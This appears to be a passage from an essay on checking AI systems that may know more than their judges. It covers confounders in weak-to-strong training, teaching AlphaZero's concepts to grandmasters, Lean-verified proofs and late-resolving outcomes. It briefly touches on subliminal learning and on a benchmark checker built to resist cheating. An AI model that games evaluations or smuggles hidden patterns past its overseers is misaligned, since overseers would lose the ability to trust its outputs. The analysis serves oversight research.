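Shared confounders are a problem here because a large network can easily represent a camera trace. Suppose the supervisor labels every photograph from the first clinic "male" and every one from the second "female", which is right for 80% of patients. Nothing predicts these labels better than the camera, so the student would probably learn to detect it. Comparing the student with the ceiling would not reveal this, because a model trained on the true labels would use the camera too. Inspecting the labels would not reveal it either, and work on subliminal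 learning suggests that labels can carry patterns nobody would notice.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that students often did worse than their supervisors when the data changed. Their remedy is to train the student on several supervisors and learn how much weight to give each one. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly tries to learn which individual labels to trust. Using several supervisors could expose a confounder if their confounders differ, because their labels would then conflict. Supervisors trained on photographs from the same two clinics would share a confounder and agree with one another, so they would not expose it.

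The original team also gives two reasons its experiment may be too easy. Future models may be much better at imitating people than GPT-4 was at imitating a smaller model. GPT-4 had also been trained on much human writing about tasks like these, so the supervisor mainly had to elicit knowledge that people had already put into words, whereas no such text exists for a cue that nobody has described.

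### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Judges can also try to learn what the model knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for the ideas behind its choices by comparing the line of play it chose with worse lines that it had considered. For each position they searched for a direction $v$ in the network's internal numbers:

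$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ are the network's internal numbers after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ are those after $t$ moves of a worse one. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps most entries at zero. When the team tested the method on known chess themes, shifting the internal numbers along the direction found for a theme helped the network solve more puzzles on that theme. AlphaZero therefore uses these themes as well as encoding them.

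To find which directions were useful for teaching, the team trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each concept. The team kept only the concepts that this weaker version did not already know and could learn, which removed 97.6% of them. It then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's own games did not represent them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built from the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and solved new ones.

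| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, which the team could not guarantee, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 40 times. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell male from female retinas also practised, but recorded sex gave an independent check on their answers.

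The grandmasters had no such check, because "correct" meant the move AlphaZero chose. A player who learned one of its bad habits would also have scored higher, and Leela's blunders show that strong programs have bad habits. The filters don't remove this risk, because a weaker copy can learn mistakes as well as insights, and a test for ideas absent from human play would also let through errors that people don't make.

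Chess allows a better test. The team could have had strong programs play out each position from both AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's original choice, to see whether AlphaZero's move won more often. This would expose a pattern that only looked good in AlphaZero's training games, unless the programs shared AlphaZero's misjudgement.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof the same way whether a person, an AI system or both wrote it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a program can verify that every step follows from the axioms.

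On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which also reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

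Experts have to read the remaining proofs, which is harder when a model attempts many problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model really solves 200 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but flawed proof for 3% of the others. Then 114 of its 314 apparent proofs, more than a third, would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such research proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

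Of the remedies discussed here, a Lean check gives the best protection against a shared confounder. The checker has no access to the training data, so a pattern in those data cannot make it accept an invalid step. The translation of the problem into Lean can still go wrong. For example, subtraction of whole numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 unless the author chooses a number type that allows negatives. Someone who forgets this may state an easier problem than the one intended, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

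Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 open problems stated in Lean, with a checker designed to withstand deliberate cheating. Another project had already translated 50 of the problems. Epoch used AI to translate the other 18 and is seeking expert review because its staff are not Lean specialists. OpenAI's model wrote the Lean versions of the ten results the company published earlier, according to a company statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Someone who understands the original problem therefore still needs to read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

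A Lean check also can't show that a result is new. Epoch AI notes that once someone publishes a solution, it may enter the training data of later models. If a model repeats that solution, its proof will be valid but won't be evidence of ability. A check also doesn't explain the proof. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted did not endorse the proofs and says that mathematics still needs human understanding and collective verification.

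### When the outcome comes late or never

Few subjects have anything like Lean. A chess game gives a result within hours, but a forecast for 2035 can't be checked until 2035, and the medical trials of ECG screening needed months or years of follow-up. Evaluators can meanwhile test a model on questions that resolve quickly and assume that its accuracy carries over to slow ones. Training a reporter on easy scenes relies on a similar assumption. But if informed people are usually right about the quick questions, a model could do well on them by predicting what those people expect, and then repeat their mistakes about the distant future.

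In other cases, nobody ever observes the outcome. Fluri and colleagues point out that if a judge jails a defendant, nobody can check a prediction that the defendant would have reoffended. The available data then share a confounder that further testing on the same data cannot reveal. Suppose that half of the defendants with a certain kind of record would reoffend if released. A judge releases only those who have a relative in court to vouch for them, and 20% of these reoffend. The files do not mention relatives. A model trained on the released defendants will predict 20% for everyone with that record, and a test on other released defendants will confirm the figure. If the court then relied on the model and released everyone with that record, half would reoffend.
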